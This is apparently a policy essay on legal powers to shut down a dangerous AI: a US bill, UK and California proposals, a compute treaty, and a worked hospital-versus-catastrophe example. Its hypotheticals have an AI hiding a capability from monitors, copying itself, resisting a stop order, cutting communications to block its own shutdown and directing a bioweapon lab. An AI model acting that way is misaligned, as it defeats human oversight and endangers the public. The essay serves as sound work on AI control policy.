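Under the emergency clause, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company might have to suspend particular accounts, end all users' access, stop the model from running, or shut it down completely.

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes this approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's text is weaker. The milder steps appear in the clause on the technical abilities that companies must maintain. When writing rules on those abilities, the Secretary must consider graduated measures, including slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling a capability, and moving the organizations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical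 infrastructure". The clause on emergency orders mentions neither the graduated measures nor critical infrastructure.

The omission matters because the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, and the incident is what the AI did. Suppose 60 hospitals use a model to check drug doses, and the model hides a dangerous capability from its monitors. If that is serious enough to justify a full shutdown, the same order might be proportionate whether the model serves 60 hospitals or none. State A would also have to consider the shutdown's effect on patients when judging proportionality.

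A court might decide that "proportionate" includes harm to patients anyway. The government could reply that Congress named critical infrastructure in one clause and left it out of the other, and American judges often presume that such omissions are deliberate. The Secretary could still use the milder measures, since the list of possible orders is not exhaustive. But an official with an hour to decide is more likely to consider hospitals if the clause she is using mentions them. One more sentence would fix this by requiring her to estimate the disruption and choose the least harmful measure likely to work.

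### An appeal that leaves the order in force

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company might wait a week for a first decision from the same official who gave the order. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

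An appeal does not suspend the order, for the good reason that a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running just by filing one. But a 72-hour outage would be over before the Secretary had to reply, so the reply could come too late to prevent patient deaths. Only the company can appeal, though hospitals might have far more to lose.

Other checks in the U.S. House of Representatives bill are also fairly weak. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. An order has no end date. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the action taken, but the bill sets no deadline and does not require an estimate of the harm the order caused. The most useful safeguard requires the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which later investigators could use to find out whether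 the threat was real.

### Britain's refusal and California's plan

Britain's government has rejected calls to give the state a "last-resort power" to shut down AI. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said in September that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". Alex Sobel's amendment would let ministers shut down data centers as well as AI systems. That is much closer to State A's shutdown than the American bill is, so the amendment has more need of a clause about hospitals.

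Calling a power a last resort suggests that ministers should try milder measures first, but it doesn't specify how sure they must be that those measures have failed, how they should count patients' deaths, or who could overrule them. The Cabinet Office is right that no national switch would reach copies of an AI in other countries. That is a good reason not to rely on a switch, but one that removed only a fifth of the danger could still be worth having.

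Ministers without the power would also still have to decide what to do in an emergency, using whatever laws they had. The US Commerce Department did this in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models through export controls. Lieu complains that officials had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world", and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is moving in the opposite direction. On November 18 he released recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. The state would set safety standards, require independent testing, and have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

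The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This condition is attractive because a refusal is much easier to prove than a danger, and because the company gets the first chance to choose a milder measure. But it doesn't cover a company that is willing to contain the system and can't, which is likely to happen once copies are running elsewhere.

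California would also get its evidence sooner, because companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident. The American bill allows 15 days, which is longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted. A METR employee told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, and the experts suggest that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. An auditor the company did not choose would also give more reliable evidence in an emergency.

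None of this is law yet. Legislators return on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". In writing the statute, they will have to define an emergency, decide whether officials must weigh harm to hospitals, and choose who reviews an order. Congress may also limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In a November summary, one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that give people more protection, but Broadband Breakfast notes that no new bill text has followed.

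### A treaty that limits computing

These laws mostly wouldn't reach foreign machines, but a treaty might. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The coalition would ban using more than 10^24 computing operations to train an AI, a limit slightly below what many recent models needed when the draft appeared. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring.

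Inspectors can count the operations used in training, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. The draft treats unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended or that the system would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training is too much, so they set the limits low. They consider a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who requires proof of imminent danger would object that the ban would mostly stop harmless projects.

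The low standard is easier to defend because stopping a training run does not cut off anyone's medical records. The draft sets a higher standard for harsher measures. A party may act against a violation elsewhere, even by disabling a facility, but only with credible evidence and as a last resort, and it must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practicable. Governments would also avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers. This is meant to make the chips easier to inspect and disable, but it would also keep most hospital records working if the chips were disabled.

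An executive council would make decisions, with the United States and China as its only initial members, each holding a veto. The head of the treaty's technical body could change some limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a good way to allow fast action while keeping it subject to review. The council is less reassuring for other countries, since none of them could overrule the two powers if they agreed. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the current path creates more.

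The treaty would not cover every uncontrolled AI, because it mainly limits training and would let people keep running existing models. The AI in State B's region might not break any training limit until it tried to build a successor.

### What officials needed to know in RAND's exercises

Officials might have to apply such rules before they know who is attacking, a key question for participants in RAND's four "Robot Insurgency" exercises on a cyberattack by AI agents. Under the American bill, the Secretary has to address the order to a particular company about a particular system, which presupposes that the attacker has been identified. The exercises suggest that emergency rules should separate measures that make sense whoever is responsible from those that depend on who it is. State A can warn hospitals, save logs and isolate infected machines without knowing who the attacker is, but disabling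 the whole region makes sense only if the attacker is an AI running there. People playing ministers don't have to face the families of dead patients, however, and four exercises can't show how often real officials would misidentify the attacker.

### Which limits each view could accept

A government could add five limits to any of these proposals. The table gives a rough idea of how supporters of each view would respond.

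| Limit | Expected value | Precaution | Proof of danger | Limits on trading lives | Distrust of catastrophic claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability | Only to correct exaggeration | No, or a very low one | Yes, a high one | Yes, but not enough alone | Only if outsiders can check it |
| Ceiling on deaths | Only to prevent abuse | Only if a worse disaster can override it | Yes, in addition to proof | Not as permission to kill up to that number | Yes |
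| Second decision-maker | If the delay costs little | If silence cannot block action | Yes, preferably State B | Yes, preferably someone who speaks for the patients | Yes, if independent |
| Automatic expiry | Yes, if renewal is quick | Yes, if renewal is quick | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with compensation | Yes, but not enough alone |

Supporters of all five views can accept the last two limits, largely because neither stops anyone from acting at the start. The first two limits would restrain a minister more, and the people who most fear catastrophe are the least willing to accept them.

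### A minimum probability or a ceiling on deaths

Suppose State A forbids any shutdown unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a shutdown would kill 170 people and have a 20% chance of preventing the catastrophe. If one million lives are at stake, a shutdown saves more lives than it takes, in expectation, when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 1,200, so the rule changes very little. If everyone's life is at stake and the chance is 1 in 2,000, the rule forbids a shutdown that would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

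In a fast emergency, the bigger problem is that the people who want to act also supply the probability estimate. If an adviser says 1 in 1,500, a minister who wants to act can ask for a new estimate. Findings are harder to adjust, so a minimum would work better as a list of what investigators must have found, such as evidence that the AI has copied itself or resisted an order to stop. The American bill's triggers are a list of this kind. But a capable AI might hide what it has done, or do something that nobody thought to include.

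Officials who apply a ceiling on deaths still have to estimate how many people a shutdown would kill. With a ceiling of 500, State A could order a shutdown on the middle estimate of 170 deaths but not on the high estimate of 700, so the rule has to specify which estimate counts. The ceiling must also cover the whole incident, or State A could order three shutdowns that each fall under the ceiling but together would be expected to kill 510 people.

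Officials may not know during an emergency which hospitals rely on the region, so their estimate of deaths could miss those at hospitals they overlooked. A limit in hours is cruder than one based on estimated deaths, but anyone can check it. State A could use both limits, and keep a list of hospitals that depend on cloud services so that officials don't have to guess when they estimate deaths.

### A second decision-maker

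Consulting a second decision-maker takes time. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, one million lives are at stake, and consulting takes an hour, during which the AI spreads enough that a shutdown would reduce the risk by 19 percent instead of 20. The delay then causes 10 expected deaths. If the shutdown would kill 170 people, consulting is worthwhile if the second person has more than a 1 in 17 chance of correctly stopping a needless shutdown. If 800 million lives are at stake, the delay causes 8,000 expected deaths, which preventing 170 deaths could never offset.

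By this arithmetic, the second decision-maker becomes less useful as the claimed catastrophe gets bigger. Yet people who fear abuse are most eager to have someone else check the biggest claims. The calculation depends on the first official's numbers being right, and the second person is there because those numbers may be wrong. The calculation is therefore a good reason to make the check quick, but not to abandon it.

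A minister's own subordinate would be a weak check. State B's government has the best claim to the role because its patients would die. Its consent would also mean that State A would not have to plead necessity under Article 25. But State B might refuse out of embarrassment or because it profits from the data center.

State B might also not answer, so the rule has to specify whether silence counts as refusal or consent. If it counts as refusal, an AI can prevent its own shutdown by cutting State B's communications. But a rule that treats silence as consent lets a dishonest minister call at night, hang up before anyone can answer, and claim State B agreed. A standby panel would reduce both problems. State A and State B could each appoint members, with someone always on duty and more than one way to reach them.

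### Expiry and later review

With automatic expiry, State A's order would end after a set period, such as 24 hours, unless the second decision-maker renewed it. Officials who wanted to extend the order would have to explain what they had learned since the last decision. This would restrain a government that used an AI as an excuse to silence protesters, because the second decision-maker would re-examine that excuse every day.

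But a copy of the AI might stay inactive until the machines come back on, so expiry should not restore everything at once. Engineers could check the hospitals' machines and reconnect them first, while the AI's accounts stayed suspended for longer. Expiry also can't help if State A has destroyed the equipment, or if patients die in the first few hours. A rule that relies on expiry should allow only measures that engineers can reverse.

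If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each time officials order a shutdown, about 999 of every 1,000 shutdowns will look unnecessary in later review, even if officials were right to order all of them. Reviewers should therefore judge each decision by what officials knew at the time. That is possible only if officials spend a few minutes before giving the order writing down what they believe, what evidence they have and which milder measures they rejected.

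Fear of punishment might also make an honest minister hesitate when the danger is real. It would be better to punish officials for inventing or hiding evidence than for making an honest mistake, and to compensate the patients' families in either case. But the prospect of an inquiry will do little to deter a minister who believes that everyone is about to die.

### State A's decision under these limits

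Suppose State A has adopted a version of all five limits. Its minister may act on her own authority to warn hospitals and ask the cloud company to suspend accounts. To disable the region, she needs specific findings about this AI, evidence that milder measures have failed, a middle estimate of fewer than 500 deaths, and the agreement of the standby panel. The order expires after 24 hours, and reviewers examine it later.

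In the original example, the rules don't let her disable the region, because her advisers have only their widely different estimates and nobody has tried suspending the accounts. She suspends them instead, which kills 5 people and cuts the risk by 15 percent. Following the rules may lose many more lives than it saves. If the AI might kill 800 million people and the chance is 1 in 400, a full shutdown would remove another 5 percent of the original risk, saving 100,000 lives in expectation but causing about 165 more hospital deaths. An expected-value reasoner who trusts those figures would say that the rules give the wrong answer. Supporters of the rules would reply that they don't trust an adviser's 1 in 400 without evidence about this AI.

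In the version with proof, investigators know that a laboratory is making a biological weapon for the AI. Suspending the accounts has failed, and the middle estimate of 170 deaths is under the ceiling. State B's government has refused to act, so a rule requiring its consent would block the shutdown, but the panel has time to meet and can decide by majority. One member might ask whether anybody has tried to stop the laboratory. Doing so would kill no patients, but a frightened minister could easily overlook it. If the police can't find the laboratory, or the AI may have paid others, the panel could approve a 24-hour shutdown and meet again before it ends.

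If the AI might get out of reach within ten minutes, no panel could meet in time. Gruetzemacher advises against automatic triggers in most cases, so a person would still have to decide. The two states could agree in advance that an official on duty may disconnect the region for two hours, much as the head of the treaty's technical body could act before the council did. The panel would meet during that time, and the official would need its approval to repeat the order. Two hours on paper records would still endanger some patients, but probably far fewer than three days would.
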